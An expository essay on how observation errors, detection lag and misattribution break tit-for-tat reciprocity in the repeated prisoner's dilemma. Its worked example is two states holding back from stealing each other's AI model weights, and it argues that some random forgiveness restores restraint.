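# Noise, detection lag and misattribution in reciprocal restraint between rivals

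## Reciprocity and the ways it can be misinformed

In reciprocal restraint, each of two rivals refrains from a harmful act as long as the other appears to refrain too. No court enforces the arrangement. Each side holds back because it expects the other to answer harm with harm and restraint with restraint. Game theorists study such arrangements mostly through the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Their best-known finding, that a player can do well by copying the other side's last move, comes from a setting where every player sees every move correctly and immediately, which rival states seldom do.

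Suppose that two states lead in artificial intelligence, and that each has an intelligence service able to break into the other's laboratories and copy the weights of its large models. Weights are the numbers a model learns during training. Training is expensive, but anyone who copies the files containing the weights can run the model. The theft can be hard to notice, partly because the owner still has its own copy. Each state would gain something by stealing but would lose more if the other stole, and each holds back for as long as the other seems to. Neither observes the other's restraint directly, so each infers it from its own network logs, some reports from agents and the absence of anything alarming.

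### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

In a prisoner's dilemma, two players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect. Here, cooperating means leaving the other side's weights alone, and defecting means stealing them. Whatever the other does, each player does better by defecting, yet both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection.

Two versions of the payoffs are in common use. One has the fixed values 5, 3, 1 and 0, which *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* (Rapoport, Seale and Colman, 2015) calls "conventional". The other is the donation game, in which a player who cooperates loses c and gives the other side a benefit b. *Adaptive dynamics of memory-one strategies in the repeated donation game* treats this game as the most basic model of reciprocity.

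| Your move | Other side's move | Your payoff, fixed values | Your payoff, benefit and cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defect | Cooperate | 5 | b |
| Cooperate | Cooperate | 3 | b − c |
| Defect | Defect | 1 | 0 |
| Cooperate | Defect | 0 | −c |

When the game is applied to weights, c is what a state gives up by not stealing them, and b is the loss that its restraint spares the other state. The game is a dilemma only if b is larger than c, which is a substantive assumption about the rivalry. If the two states care only about their relative position, the thief gains exactly what the victim loses, so b equals c and mutual restraint is worth nothing to either state. The argument that b is larger than c depends on harms that do not benefit the thief, such as the harm done when stolen weights leak to third parties.

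Two players who meet once will both defect. Repetition can change this if they care enough about the future. The discount factor δ measures this concern as the weight, between 0 and 1, that a player puts on the next period relative to the present one. With monthly periods and δ = 0.9, a payoff next month counts for 0.9 of the same payoff today, and a payoff in two months counts for 0.81 of it.

Now suppose that your rival answers any theft with a theft of its own in the following period, and that you consider stealing once and then going back to restraint. You save c today. Next period you lose b, because the rival steals instead of holding back, and that loss is worth δb to you today. The theft does not pay if δb ≥ c, or

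δ ≥ c/b.

The threshold is the same if the rival never cooperates again after a theft. Stealing then brings b once and nothing afterwards, while restraint brings b − c in every period, a stream worth (b − c)/(1 − δ). Restraint is worth at least as much as stealing exactly when δ ≥ c/b. If the victim of a theft loses three times what the thief gains, for example, δ must be at least one third. *Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation* (Nowak, 2006) gives the rule in a form that biologists use, replacing δ with the probability of another encounter between the same two individuals. In this form, reciprocity can sustain cooperation only if that probability exceeds c/b.

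With the fixed payoffs, the discount factor δ at which stealing stops being worthwhile depends on what the thief plans to do next. Against a rival that copies your moves, stealing for ever gains nothing once δ reaches 1/2. Stealing once and then returning to restraint yields 5 and then 0 instead of 3 and 3, and gains nothing once δ reaches 2/3. A player with a discount factor of at least 2/3 has no reason to try either.

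### Tit-for-tat when every move is visible

The rival in the first calculation was playing tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other side's last observed move. Robert Axelrod of the University of Michigan made the rule famous. His *Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1980) reported a computer tournament with 14 entrants, mostly experts in game theory, who each sent in a program. Each program played 200 rounds against every other, against a copy of itself and against a program that moved at random, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Axelrod ranked the programs by total points. Two programs would score 600 each if they always cooperated with each other and 200 each if they always defected. Tit-for-tat came first with an average of 504, and the random program came last with 276.

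Tit-for-tat also won Axelrod's second contest, which *More Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Axelrod, 1980) describes. The 62 entrants could study the results of the first contest before they designed their programs. The length of each match was now random, which made it harder to plan a betrayal for the last move.

Axelrod attributed tit-for-tat's success to four traits: it is nice (it never defects first), it retaliates, it forgives once the other side cooperates again, and it is easy to understand. The first-tournament scores that Rapoport and colleagues reprint support the value of niceness. The top eight programs were all nice, and any two of them earned about 600 points each when they met. Their totals differed mainly because of how they scored against the seven programs that defected first. Against one of those seven, tit-for-tat earned 597 points and the eighth-placed program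 earned 194.

Tit-for-tat cannot outscore an opponent, however, because it defects only after the other side has done so. It can fall behind, but only by the points lost to one unanswered defection. The twelfth-placed program beat it by 230 points to 225, both far below the 600 each could have earned by cooperating throughout. This may matter more to a state that worries about its standing relative to a rival than it did under Axelrod's scoring. When Rapoport and colleagues ranked the same programs by matches won, tit-for-tat came last. They also split the fifteen programs into three groups of five, with the group winners meeting in a final, and worked through all 756,756 ways of doing so. Tit-for-tat won 11 per cent of these tournaments and the original runner-up 30 per cent, while the eight "nice" programs, those that never defected first, together won 99.7 per cent. The lesson seems to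 be that never defecting first worked well under a wide range of arrangements, but that tit-for-tat's own first place owed a good deal to the other programs entered and the scoring.

More important for two states with spies, every program in both tournaments learned its opponent's true last move before choosing its next one. Tit-for-tat does worse when players have what Nowak calls "trembling hands" or "fuzzy minds", because an accidental defection starts a long run of retaliation, the echo. When every move is visible, tit-for-tat is also "fair" in the technical sense that it holds the two sides' average payoffs equal. *Unbeatable imitation of a friend* (2025) notes that this generally fails when players make errors of observation.

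### Errors of deed and errors of sight

Noise is any gap between what one side intended or did and what the other side observes. It includes several kinds of mishap, which differ mainly in who can tell that something has gone wrong.

An implementation error occurs when a side does something it did not intend, and can know that it did. Suppose a government orders its services to leave the rival's laboratories alone, but a contractor who never received the order copies a set of weights. The victim is right that a theft took place, and is mistaken only if it infers that the government has changed its policy. The government can find out what happened and decide what to do about it. *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* (2025) models such errors as a fixed chance that a player who means to cooperate defects instead, for instance for lack of resources.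 In that model a player who means to defect always succeeds, whereas in espionage planned thefts sometimes fail.

In a false alarm, a side perceives a defection that did not happen. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) gives the example of the Democratic National Committee, which told the FBI before the 2018 American midterm elections that Russian hackers were apparently trying to get into its voter database. The intruders were actually hackers whom the party's Michigan branch had hired to simulate a Russian attack. The accused in such a case knows that it is innocent, but the accuser cannot tell, because a guilty party would also deny the charge.

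A state can also raise a false alarm after observing its rival accurately. *Response of social norms to individual differences in error-proneness* (2025) distinguishes perception errors, in which an observer mistakes cooperation for defection or the reverse, from assessment errors, in which an observer can reach the wrong verdict even after reading the act correctly. For example, a state may correctly detect its rival inside a laboratory's network but wrongly conclude that the rival took the weights, when it had only looked around. If both sides tolerate looking around, the state has inferred a defection that did not happen.

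A missed detection is the reverse case, in which a defection takes place and the victim never learns of it. Clean examples are scarce because defections that stay hidden don't get reported. The closest example Baliga and colleagues offer is Stuxnet, a computer worm that made centrifuges malfunction at the Iranian nuclear facility at Natanz over more than a year. The Iranians blamed faulty parts, incompetent engineering or sabotage by their own people. Stuxnet was sabotage rather than theft, but the concealment worked in the same way as it would for a spy. Iran might still not know the real cause if European security researchers had not eventually found the worm, which was infecting computers all over the world.

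*Incomplete Reputation Information and Punishment in Indirect Reciprocity* (2025) models missed detections in a setting where third parties repay a player according to its reputation. Observers recognise a defection with probability q_p and otherwise take it for cooperation. If players can respond to a bad reputation only by withholding cooperation, cooperation is stable only if q_p × b > c, where b is what the recipient gains from cooperation and c is what the cooperator gives up. When b is three times c, observers must catch more than one defection in three. As long as the condition holds, nobody defects, so there is nothing to miss and players earn the full b − c. Missed detections therefore weaken the deterrent but, unlike false alarms, do not on their own start conflicts between sides that are both cooperating.

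Misattribution means that a victim blames a real defection on the wrong party. In 1998 the US Department of Defense found intruders retrieving sensitive data from military networks. The attacks came by way of Abu Dhabi while the United States was preparing for possible military action over weapons inspections in Iraq, and the investigation, known as Solar Sunrise, first pointed to Iraq. Baliga and colleagues, who draw on such cases to model deterrence with several possible attackers, report that Washington even sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi. The intruders turned out to be three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.

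Misattribution cannot occur in the two-player game, because a theft that one player did not commit must be the other's. It requires a third party, who may want the confusion. When a state blames its rival for an outsider's theft, the effect on the pair is the same as a false alarm, because the rival faces retaliation for something it did not do. The outsider escapes retaliation, as it would if the theft had gone undetected. One mistake therefore does the damage of both a false alarm and a missed detection. The accuser is also harder to dissuade, because it has good evidence that a theft occurred.

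Then there is lateness. The detection lag L is the number of periods between a defection and the earliest response to it. In the tournaments L was always 1. When the response comes L periods after the theft, the thief still saves c today, but the loss of b is now worth only δ^L × b, and restraint requires

δ^L ≥ c/b.

Suppose again that b is three times c, and that each state discounts at 0.9 a month. The threat of retaliation is then just strong enough with a lag of ten months (0.9 to the tenth power is about 0.35), but not with a lag of eleven. Stuxnet ran for more than eleven months, so it is an example of lag as well as of missed detection. While such an operation is going on, the victim cannot tell whether it will turn out to be a case of lag or of missed detection.

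### Whether both sides see the same evidence

The harm an error does also depends on whether the other side knows about it. Game theorists call monitoring perfect when every player sees every move accurately. Monitoring is public when the evidence may be wrong but both sides see the same evidence and know that they do. It is private when each side has its own evidence.

The two states could accept an inspector who publishes a monthly finding on whether either has stolen from the other. The inspector will sometimes be wrong. But if the inspector wrongly accuses the first state, that state has also read the finding, so it expects the second to retaliate, can recognise the retaliation as a response to the finding, and may choose to let it pass. Without the inspector, the second state's security team might misread a log, and its government might conclude that the first has stolen and steal in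 return. The first state, knowing of no theft on its own part, would see the retaliation as an unprovoked attack.

In *The co-evolution of direct, indirect and generalized reciprocity*, Pal, Hilbe and Glynatsi (2024) model private evidence by assuming that each player who watches an interaction between two others mistakes cooperation for defection, or the reverse, with probability ε, independently of other onlookers. Two onlookers then disagree about the same act with probability 2ε(1 − ε), which is 18 per cent when ε is 10 per cent. Players never misjudge their own interactions. That assumption does not fit theft by computer, where the victim is a party to the act but may be the last to learn of it.

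Monitoring between states that spy on each other is mostly private. This is partly by choice, because a state that publishes its evidence also reveals how it detected the spying. Governments do accuse one another in public, but this makes only the claim public, and the accused still has not seen the logs it is based on.

*How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Wu and Axelrod, 1995) discusses three remedies: generosity, which lets some defections pass; contrition, which accepts punishment for one's own mistaken defection without striking back; and win-stay, lose-shift, which repeats a move after a good payoff and changes it after a bad one. A fourth remedy is to wait for further evidence before responding, and a fifth is to retaliate only when the culprit is clear. Wu and Axelrod describe noise as random errors in implementing a choice. This is the only kind of error that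 the player who makes it can know about, and contrition depends on that knowledge. A state that faces retaliation over a false alarm has no mistake of its own to be contrite about, and waiting helps it only if the accuser's evidence improves with time. The choice of remedy therefore depends on which kind of error dominates.

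## How one mistake undoes tit-for-tat

Two states, A and B, both play tit-for-tat in monthly periods. In month 2 a contractor working for B steals from A against orders, and after that nobody makes another mistake. With the fixed payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the months run as follows.

| Month | A | B | A's payoff | B's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Holds back | Holds back | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | Holds back | Steals (by accident) | 0 | 5 |
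| 3 | Steals | Holds back | 5 | 0 |
| 4 | Holds back | Steals | 0 | 5 |
| 5 | Steals | Holds back | 5 | 0 |

A steals in month 3 in response to month 2. That same month, B copies A's earlier restraint and stops stealing, then answers A's reprisal in month 4. The two states keep taking turns, each stealing every second month. This is the echo, which Herrera and Kydd (2023) trace through the same steps in *Don't Look Back in Anger*. Each side now averages 2.5 a month instead of 3. The loss is larger in the donation game. Only one state holds back in any month, so each averages (b − c)/2, half of what mutual restraint would bring.

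A false alarm has nearly the same effect. If A had only imagined the theft in month 2, every move from month 3 on would match the table, but A would have committed the first real theft.

Neither side gains by keeping the echo going. If B let A's reprisal pass and held back in month 4, A would hold back too, because it is copying B's restraint in month 3, and the two would be at peace again. Counted from month 4, peace is worth (b − c)/(1 − δ) to B and the echo is worth (b − δc)/(1 − δ²). Peace is worth more exactly when δ > c/b, the same condition under which the threat of retaliation deters a theft. So if B is patient enough for tit-for-tat to restrain it, it would also do better to break the echo. Herrera and Kydd note that tit-for-tat is therefore not "subgame perfect" with itself, meaning that after some histories a player does better by departing from the rule. But to break the echo,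 B has to recognise the theft in month 3 as a reprisal, which it may not do.

### What a second mistake does

In every month of an echo, one state is due to steal and the other is due to hold back. If the state due to steal fails to do so, perhaps because it never noticed the theft it would be avenging, both hold back and peace returns. If the state due to hold back steals by mistake, or because it wrongly believes it has been robbed, both steal. Each then copies the other's theft, and this mutual defection lasts until one of them makes another mistake. That mistake only brings back the echo, so getting from mutual defection to peace normally takes two mistakes, the second by the state due to steal.

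*Include noise*, a page in the documentation for the Axelrod software library, gives a sample match from a prisoner's dilemma simulation. One flipped move in round 4 led to three rounds of alternating defection, and a second flipped move then left both players defecting.

The echo alternates only because both sides move at once. Neill (2001), in *Optimality Under Noise*, compares this with a game in which the players take turns. In that game, one accidental defection leads directly to mutual punishment, because each player copies the move just before its own, so every later move is also a defection. *Diffusion and pattern formation in spatial games* (2024) says two tit-for-tat players lock into mutual defection after one mistake, which is true when they take turns but not when they move simultaneously. Two intelligence services that run operations all year are probably closer to the simultaneous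 game, though a government that waits for the other's response before deciding anything is taking turns.

### Why rare errors do as much damage as frequent ones

If errors continue, each state independently does the opposite of what tit-for-tat prescribes with probability ε each month. An intended theft is as likely to turn into restraint as intended restraint is to turn into theft. *Payoff Control in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Hao, Li and Zhou, 2018) sets out the general method for players who look back one move, which is to write down the chance of getting from each outcome to each other outcome in one round. For two tit-for-tat players with ε = 1 per cent, the chances in per cent are these.

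| This month | Next month: neither steals | Only A steals | Only B steals | Both steal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither steals | 98.01 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Only A steals | 0.99 | 0.01 | 98.01 | 0.99 |
| Only B steals | 0.99 | 98.01 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| Both steal | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 98.01 |

Every row adds up to 100, and so does every column. Because the columns add up to 100, if the four outcomes are equally likely this month, they are equally likely next month and every month after that. No other set of probabilities reproduces itself in this way, because errors can move the players from any outcome to any other. Play therefore drifts towards a 25 per cent chance of each outcome. Each state then holds back half the time, and the average payoff is (5 + 3 + 1 + 0)/4 = 2.25 instead of 3, or (b − c)/2 in the donation game.

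The columns add up to 100 for any error rate ε, so the limit is the same whether the rate is 1 per cent, half that or a thousandth of it. *Duality between cooperation and defection in the presence of tit-for-tat* (2017) points out that two players who never err earn b − c a round for ever, but at any error rate above zero the long-run average is (b − c)/2. Starting well doesn't raise this average. Yi, Baek and Choi (2016) explain in *Combination with anti-tit-for-tat remedies problems of tit-for-tat* that errors free the players from whatever loop they are in after a time on the order of 1/ε rounds, and the long-run odds no longer depend on how they began.

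What a low error rate does buy is time. A state holds back next month if its rival held back and it makes no error, or if its rival stole and it does make one. It follows that the chance of restraint moves closer to one half by a factor of 1 − 2ε each month, and in month t it is

1/2 + (1 − 2ε)^t / 2.

With ε at 1 per cent, the first mistake by either side comes after about 50 months on average. The chance that a given state is holding back is 68 per cent in month 50, 57 per cent in month 100 and 51 per cent in month 200.

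Simulations support this. In the 1,000-round games in *Diffusion and pattern formation in spatial games*, tit-for-tat players averaged about 3 points when errors were very rare. Their scores shifted towards 2.25 as the error rate neared one in a thousand, or about one mistake per player per game. Molander (1985), in *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment*, had already shown that tit-for-tat's performance "deteriorates drastically at arbitrarily low noise levels". He also claimed that two tit-for-tat players in a noisy match earn no more than a player who tosses a coin. Glynatsi (2017), in *Another side of Tit For Tat*, simulated 500-round matches at a range of error rates and found that this was true. At very low rates, though, the claim does not hold over only 500 rounds. With one error in a thousand moves, the formula above still gives each side a 68 per cent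 chance of cooperating in round 500.

In an experiment with people, noise also lowered cooperation when a participant's partner played strict tit-for-tat (Van Lange, Ouwerkerk and Tazelaar, *How to Overcome the Detrimental Effects of Noise in Social Interaction*).

The 50 per cent limit is an average over an endless future, however, and no government weighs the distant future as heavily as the present. *Evolutionary dynamics of memory-based strategies in repeated and structured social interactions* (2025) notes that once players discount, the starting point matters after all. Two states that begin at peace and discount at δ keep, in present value, this share of the gains from mutual restraint:

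1/2 + (1 − δ)(1 − 2ε) / (2 − 2δ(1 − 2ε)).

With an error rate ε of 1 per cent and a monthly discount factor δ of 0.9, the rivals keep about 92 per cent of the value of unbroken cooperation, because most of the losses come too late to count for much. With δ at 0.99, they keep about 66 per cent. Patience makes the threat of retaliation effective, but it also means the rivals lose more from the eventual decay.

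### False alarms and missed detections on their own

Real errors are seldom symmetric. Let α be the chance that a state sees a theft when its rival held back, and let μ be the chance that it sees nothing when its rival stole. Restraint then turns into theft with probability α each time one state copies the other, and theft turns back into restraint with probability μ. In the long run these two flows must balance, which means that each state holds back in a share of months equal to

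μ/(α + μ).

Under tit-for-tat, each state holds back half the time in the long run if false alarms and missed thefts are equally likely. If there are only false alarms, restraint eventually ends. The first false alarm starts an echo, in which the two states take turns stealing, and the next turns the echo into mutual defection. This is permanent because every theft is noticed and answered. If each state has a 1 per cent chance a month of being wrongly accused while it holds back (α), the echo starts after about 50 months on average. Mutual defection takes about 100 months more, since only one state at a time is holding back during an echo and can be wrongly accused.

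If there are only missed detections, the share is one. Two states that begin with restraint never leave it, and if one of them does steal, the resulting echo ends with the first reprisal that goes unnoticed. The weakness is in deterrence. A theft raises the chance of a reprisal from α to 1 − μ, so with a detection lag of L months it fails to pay only if

δ^L × (1 − α − μ) ≥ c/b.

As before, b = 3c and δ = 0.9. If there are no false alarms and the victim responds to a detected theft the following month, cheating benefits the thief once the victim misses more than about 63 per cent of thefts.

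Between these extremes, poor detection can help. If each state misses half of the thefts against it and raises a false alarm in 1 per cent of quiet months, both hold back 98 per cent of the time. Stealing still doesn't pay with a lag of up to three months, but it does with a lag of four. Missed thefts go unpunished, which has the same effect as the deliberate forgiveness in generous tit-for-tat. Treating μ as fixed is also optimistic, because a state that learns how much its rival overlooks has a reason to look for quieter ways to steal.

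In *Simulating International Cooperation under Uncertainty*, Signorino (1996) simulated a wide range of strategies under asymmetric noise. "Negative" noise, which turns cooperation into defection, pushed easily provoked strategies into out-of-step retaliation or perpetual defection. "Positive" noise, which turns defection into cooperation, moved forgiving strategies out of both conditions but also opened them to exploitation. When he mixed the two, the results showed both effects. The algebra predicts this pattern for tit-for-tat, and the simulations suggest that it extends to other reciprocal rules, some of which soften the damage.

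Herrera and Kydd report Signorino's view that negative noise is more common than positive noise between states, and their own examples tend to support it. In 1999, during the Kosovo war, American aircraft working from an outdated map hit the Chinese embassy, killing three people. It is harder to think of a planned attack that turned by mistake into a friendly act. Espionage may well be an exception, because it is meant to stay secret, and an undetected theft is positive noise from the victim's point of view.

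Herrera and Kydd recall that tit-for-tat came first again when Axelrod added symmetrical misperception to a tournament, because positive errors kept ending the feuds that negative errors had started. This result doesn't show that noise did little harm, because a strategy can outscore the other entrants and still earn much less than it would have without noise.

### Reprisals that arrive late

So far each reprisal has followed its cause by a month. Suppose instead that a state needs ten months to detect a theft and answer it. A's conduct in month 12 then depends on B's in month 2, and B's conduct in month 22 depends on A's in month 12. Month 13 belongs to a separate chain that runs back to month 3. A lag of L periods splits the game into L separate, interleaved games of tit-for-tat, each of which can be at peace, in an echo or in mutual defection regardless of the others.

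With a lag L of ten months, the theft by B's contractor in month 2 leads to one theft every ten months, by A and B in turn. Under the fixed payoffs, each side loses an average of only 1/(2L) of a point a month to this echo, or 0.05 when L is 10. Further errors also spread more slowly. With ε at 1 per cent, each state has a 91 per cent chance of holding back in month 100, compared with 57 per cent when the lag is one month. The probability still tends to one half, but it takes ten times as long to approach that limit.

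In theory, lag weakens deterrence but makes the echo milder. However, it also makes reprisals hard to recognise. B suffers a theft in month 12, after nine months in which neither side did anything. To see it as a reprisal, B would have to know about its contractor's theft, remember it, and know that A takes about ten months to respond. In practice A's lag would vary, so B wouldn't know which month to look back to. B will probably conclude that A has broken a nine-month peace.

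Detection lag can leave both sides equally aggrieved over a theft that really took place. Misperception can produce the same grievance without any lag. Herrera and Kydd work through a game in which both players use contrite tit-for-tat and one mistakes cooperation for defection. Each comes to see its own defections as justified punishments and the other's as unprovoked, and each is reasoning correctly from its own half of the record.

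Lag also makes long mistakes worse. If the contractor stays in A's network for six months, copying new weights each month, the intrusion starts an echo in six of the ten interleaved games. Ten months after the contractor began, A begins six months of retaliatory theft, and B later retaliates for those thefts. With a lag of one month, A would have retaliated by the second month of the intrusion, and B might have investigated the reprisal and stopped the intrusion then.

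### Trouble from a third party

Suppose now that neither state has made a mistake, but an outsider steals A's weights in month 2. If A blames B, it steals from B in month 3, B retaliates in month 4, and the rest follows the first table. The two states are now in a feud, although both meant to cooperate and had done so until A blamed B. Herrera and Kydd give an example from civil war, in which a government sees rebels launch a large attack and wrongly infers that a neighbouring state is arming them, when their support comes from elsewhere.

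Such mistakes count towards α, the false-alarm rate. If outsiders steal from each state once in twenty months on average, and the victim blames the other state one time in five, α is 1 per cent. If the victims never overlook or excuse a real theft by the rival, these false alarms alone lead to permanent mutual defection after about 150 months. A can also wrongly blame an outsider for something B did, which counts towards μ and can end an echo. An outsider who profits from the feud can steal again whenever it dies down, whereas ordinary noise doesn't depend on the state of the feud.

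Third parties can do harm even when every victim knows who robbed it. In *Crosstalk in concurrent repeated games impedes direct reciprocity*, Reiter, Hilbe and colleagues (2018) study players who each have several partners and remember separately how each one last behaved. In each interaction, a player has a probability γ, the crosstalk rate, of acting on its memory of its previous partner instead of its present one. The player may have confused the two or may be consciously passing on the treatment it received. The model covers both cases because the resulting behaviour is the same.

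Reiter and colleagues placed one player who always defects among tit-for-tat players. Without crosstalk, the defector disrupted cooperation only with its own partners. With any positive rate of crosstalk, it eventually turned every other player into a defector, on any network of partners. In one simulation, 24 tit-for-tat players surrounded a single defector on a five-by-five grid, with γ at one half and b three times c, and cooperation died out. When the 24 instead played generous tit-for-tat, forgiving one defection in three, only the defector's neighbours lost much.

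Tit-for-tat collapses here because it only copies. Each move by a tit-for-tat player repeats an earlier move by someone else, which repeats a still earlier one. Without crosstalk, this chain of copies stays between the same two players and goes back to their first, cooperative moves. With crosstalk, the chain sometimes switches to another partner, and given enough rounds it will lead back to the constant defector, whose move copied nobody. Every player along the chain then repeats that defection, because none of them forgives it. An ordinary implementation error, by contrast, stays within the relationship in which it occurred.

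Between states, crosstalk might be a general change of policy, in which a government responds to a theft by some third country by loosening the rules for its intelligence services everywhere, including against a rival that had kept to the arrangement. The model assumes that the outsider always defects and picks at random who interacts next, so it can't be used to estimate how quickly restraint would fail between two governments with a few well-known adversaries. But even with only A, B and one outsider that never holds back, any positive rate of crosstalk is enough to bring both A and B to constant theft.

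## The case for forgiving some defections

An echo continues because each state answers every theft it sees. Generous tit-for-tat still meets restraint with restraint, but it lets each theft pass with a fixed probability q. After B's contractor steals in month 2, A is due to steal in month 3. With probability q, A holds back and both states return to restraint. If A does steal, B has the same chance of ending the echo in month 4. On average, (1 − q)/q reprisals take place before one side lets a theft pass, or two if q is one third.

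Generosity also gets the states out of mutual defection, which two tit-for-tat players escape only by making further mistakes. The table gives the long-run share of months in which each state holds back, first when each does the opposite of what it intended 1 per cent of the time, and then when the only errors are false alarms, at 1 per cent a month. A thief gains c from the theft itself, and the table also shows what it can expect to lose in the month after if b is three times c and δ is 0.9.

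| Share of thefts forgiven (q) | Average reprisals after one accidental theft | Restraint with implementation errors | Restraint with false alarms only | Thief's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Endless | 50% | 0% | 2.7c |
| 1 in 10 | 9 | 92% | 92% | 2.4c |
| 1 in 3 | 2 | 97% | 98% | 1.8c |
| 6 in 10 | 0.7 | 98% | 99% | 1.1c |

Forgiving one theft in ten restores most of the lost restraint and weakens the deterrent by only a tenth. Raising that to six in ten restores little more and leaves theft barely unprofitable.

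### How much forgiveness is safe

T is the payoff from stealing while the other side holds back, R is the payoff from mutual restraint, P is the payoff from mutual theft, and S is the payoff from holding back while the other side steals. Suppose A plays generous tit-for-tat, mistakes are rare, and B values next month's payoff as much as this month's.

B could steal once and then return to restraint. It gets T this month. Next month it gets R if A forgives and S if A retaliates, so it expects T + qR + (1 − q)S over the two months, compared with 2R for holding back throughout. The theft gains nothing if

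q ≤ 1 − (T − R)/(R − S).

B could also steal every month. A would then hold back in a share q of months, giving B an average of qT + (1 − q)P, which is no better than R if

q ≤ (R − P)/(T − P).

B has no cleverer plan, because A remembers only B's last move and B therefore faces the same choice every month. The largest safe forgiveness rate is whichever limit is lower:

q = min{1 − (T − R)/(R − S), (R − P)/(T − P)}.

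With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the two limits are 1/3 and 1/2, so A can forgive up to one theft in three. In the donation game both limits equal 1 − c/b. If B discounts the future, the limit falls to 1 − c/(δb), which is 63 per cent for b = 3c and δ = 0.9. This is also the share of thefts that a victim could miss before cheating became worthwhile. A longer detection lag lowers the limit further.

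Molander concluded in 1985 that some unconditional generosity could repair the damage noise does to tit-for-tat without exposing the generous player to exploitation. According to "Forgiveness Math", a *Discover* magazine account of later work by the mathematicians Karl Sigmund and Martin Nowak, Molander arrived at the figure of one third by trial and error.

Applying the formula requires knowing what B values, and A can only guess at that. If the two states care only about their relative position, so that b equals c, the safe rate of forgiveness is zero.

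Generous tit-for-tat also shares a weakness with the strict rule, in that a player would often do better not to retaliate against a defection. If B is generous too and q is below the limit, A loses more by retaliating than it gains, so A would rather forgive every time. If B knew this, nothing would deter B from defecting. In the donation game, A is indifferent between retaliating and forgiving only when q is exactly at the limit.

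### Why the timing must stay unpredictable

If A announces that it will overlook the first theft in each quarter, B can steal once a quarter without retaliation. B's deliberate thefts then use up an allowance meant for accidents, so the next real accident starts an echo. If A instead forgives at random, B can't count on any particular theft being forgiven, even if it knows that q is one third. Discover makes the same point about Molander's figure, which is an average and not a promise to forgive every third defection. A government is unlikely to toss a coin over stolen secrets, but its decision can be nearly as unpredictable if it depends on things B cannot see, such as what else ministers have to deal with that week.

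A lenient strategy punishes only after two or more defections. In the simplest version, tit-for-two-tats, a state steals only after its rival has stolen in two consecutive months, so a single accident provokes no reprisal. With an error rate of 1 per cent, a given state makes two mistakes in a row about once in 10,000 months. Even then, the victim retaliates only once, and the other state does not respond because it is lenient too.

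But tit-for-two-tats is completely predictable. A rival that steals every second month never suffers a reprisal, and with the fixed payoffs it averages 4 points a month while its victim averages 1.5. Discover reports that tit-for-two-tats would have won Axelrod's first tournament if anybody had entered it, but that it finished twenty-fourth in the second because other entrants had written programs that defected every other round.

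Neither rule works well when a contractor stays in A's network for six months. Under tit-for-two-tats, only the first month goes unpunished. Under generous tit-for-tat with q at one third, all six months would go unpunished in about one in 700 such cases.

### When generosity wins in simulations

In 1991 Nowak and Sigmund simulated a population of 100 strategies, each with a randomly chosen degree of forgiveness, in which high scorers multiplied and low scorers died out. Nowak's home-made random number generator at first produced too many tit-for-tat players, and generous strategies seemed to win easily. With a proper generator, unconditional defection took over, but generous strategies won again when tit-for-tat made up as little as 1 per cent of the starting population. Defectors then dominated for about 100 generations before running out of players to exploit. Sigmund told Discover that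 cooperation needs a police force, which then dies out. Tit-for-tat played that role in the simulation, spreading at the defectors' expense until generous tit-for-tat displaced it by about generation 300.

States don't reproduce, so the simulation's sequence of generations has no direct counterpart in relations between them. But the simulation suggests that generosity works well for preserving restraint among players who already reciprocate and poorly for establishing it among players who don't.

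Jonathan Bendor, Roderick Kramer and Suzanne Stout ran a computer tournament for a noisy prisoner's dilemma in 1991. Tit-for-tat did rather poorly, and the successful entries were mostly generous, meaning they cooperated more than their partners did. Peter Kollock similarly concluded from simulations in 1993 that a forgiving strategy does better than an eye for an eye when one player may misperceive another's contribution. *Cooperative Strategies in Low Noise Environments* (1996) examined this claim for settings where errors are uncommon, calling it important and noting that it went against Axelrod's praise of tit-for-tat.

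Whether forgiving some defections raises a player's score depends on the error rate and on its opponents. In a 200-round match with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, if one move in a thousand goes wrong, two tit-for-tat players each lose about 20 of a possible 600 points to echoes of retaliation. A player that forgives one defection in three avoids nearly all of that loss, but against a constant defector it scores about 66 points less than tit-for-tat would. At this error rate, forgiveness improves a player's average score only if it meets at least roughly four reciprocators for every constant defector. If one move in a hundred goes wrong, each tit-for-tat player loses about 108 points to echoes, and forgiveness helps even when half of the opponents are constant defectors. For a state with a single rival, the proportion of reciprocators becomes the probability that the rival is one, and the rarer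 errors are, the higher that probability must be for forgiveness to help.

Very frequent errors also weaken the case for generosity. Van Lange and colleagues, summarising Kollock's simulations, report that when errors occurred in at least every second round, the best reciprocal rule was a stingy one that gave back slightly less than it had received. At that error rate, the other player could no longer infer anything from a generous move.

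More recent work supports generosity, though not as a way to win. *A new preprint* (2025) announces a rerun of Axelrod's second tournament, extended to every strategy its authors could obtain. Tit-for-tat did not win, and the best of Axelrod's original entrants came sixteenth. Nearly all of the top fifteen were sophisticated strategies trained by reinforcement learning, a method based on trial and reward. The announcement still recommends generosity in noisy settings and quick retaliation in short matches, so its advice for a short, noisy match is unclear.

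### What people do when they know about errors

Simulated players don't hold grudges or suspect motives, so Van Lange and colleagues tested people. Each round, participants received ten coins and chose how many to give to a partner. A coin was worth half a guilder to the participant and a whole guilder to the partner. The money was hypothetical, but participants believed that higher earnings would improve their chances in a prize draw. The partner was a computer program, which in each round gave either as many coins as it had received in the previous round or one more. In the noisy conditions, the computer took two coins off a gift in 8 of the 53 rounds, and participants knew that this could happen.

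Without noise, participants gave an average of 7.6 coins to the strict program and 6.8 to the generous one, not a significant difference. With noise, gifts to the strict program fell to between 4.6 and 5.5 coins, depending on whose gifts the computer had cut. Gifts to the generous program stayed between 6.3 and 6.8. The drop in gifts to the strict program was visible by the third block of six rounds, after only two errors.

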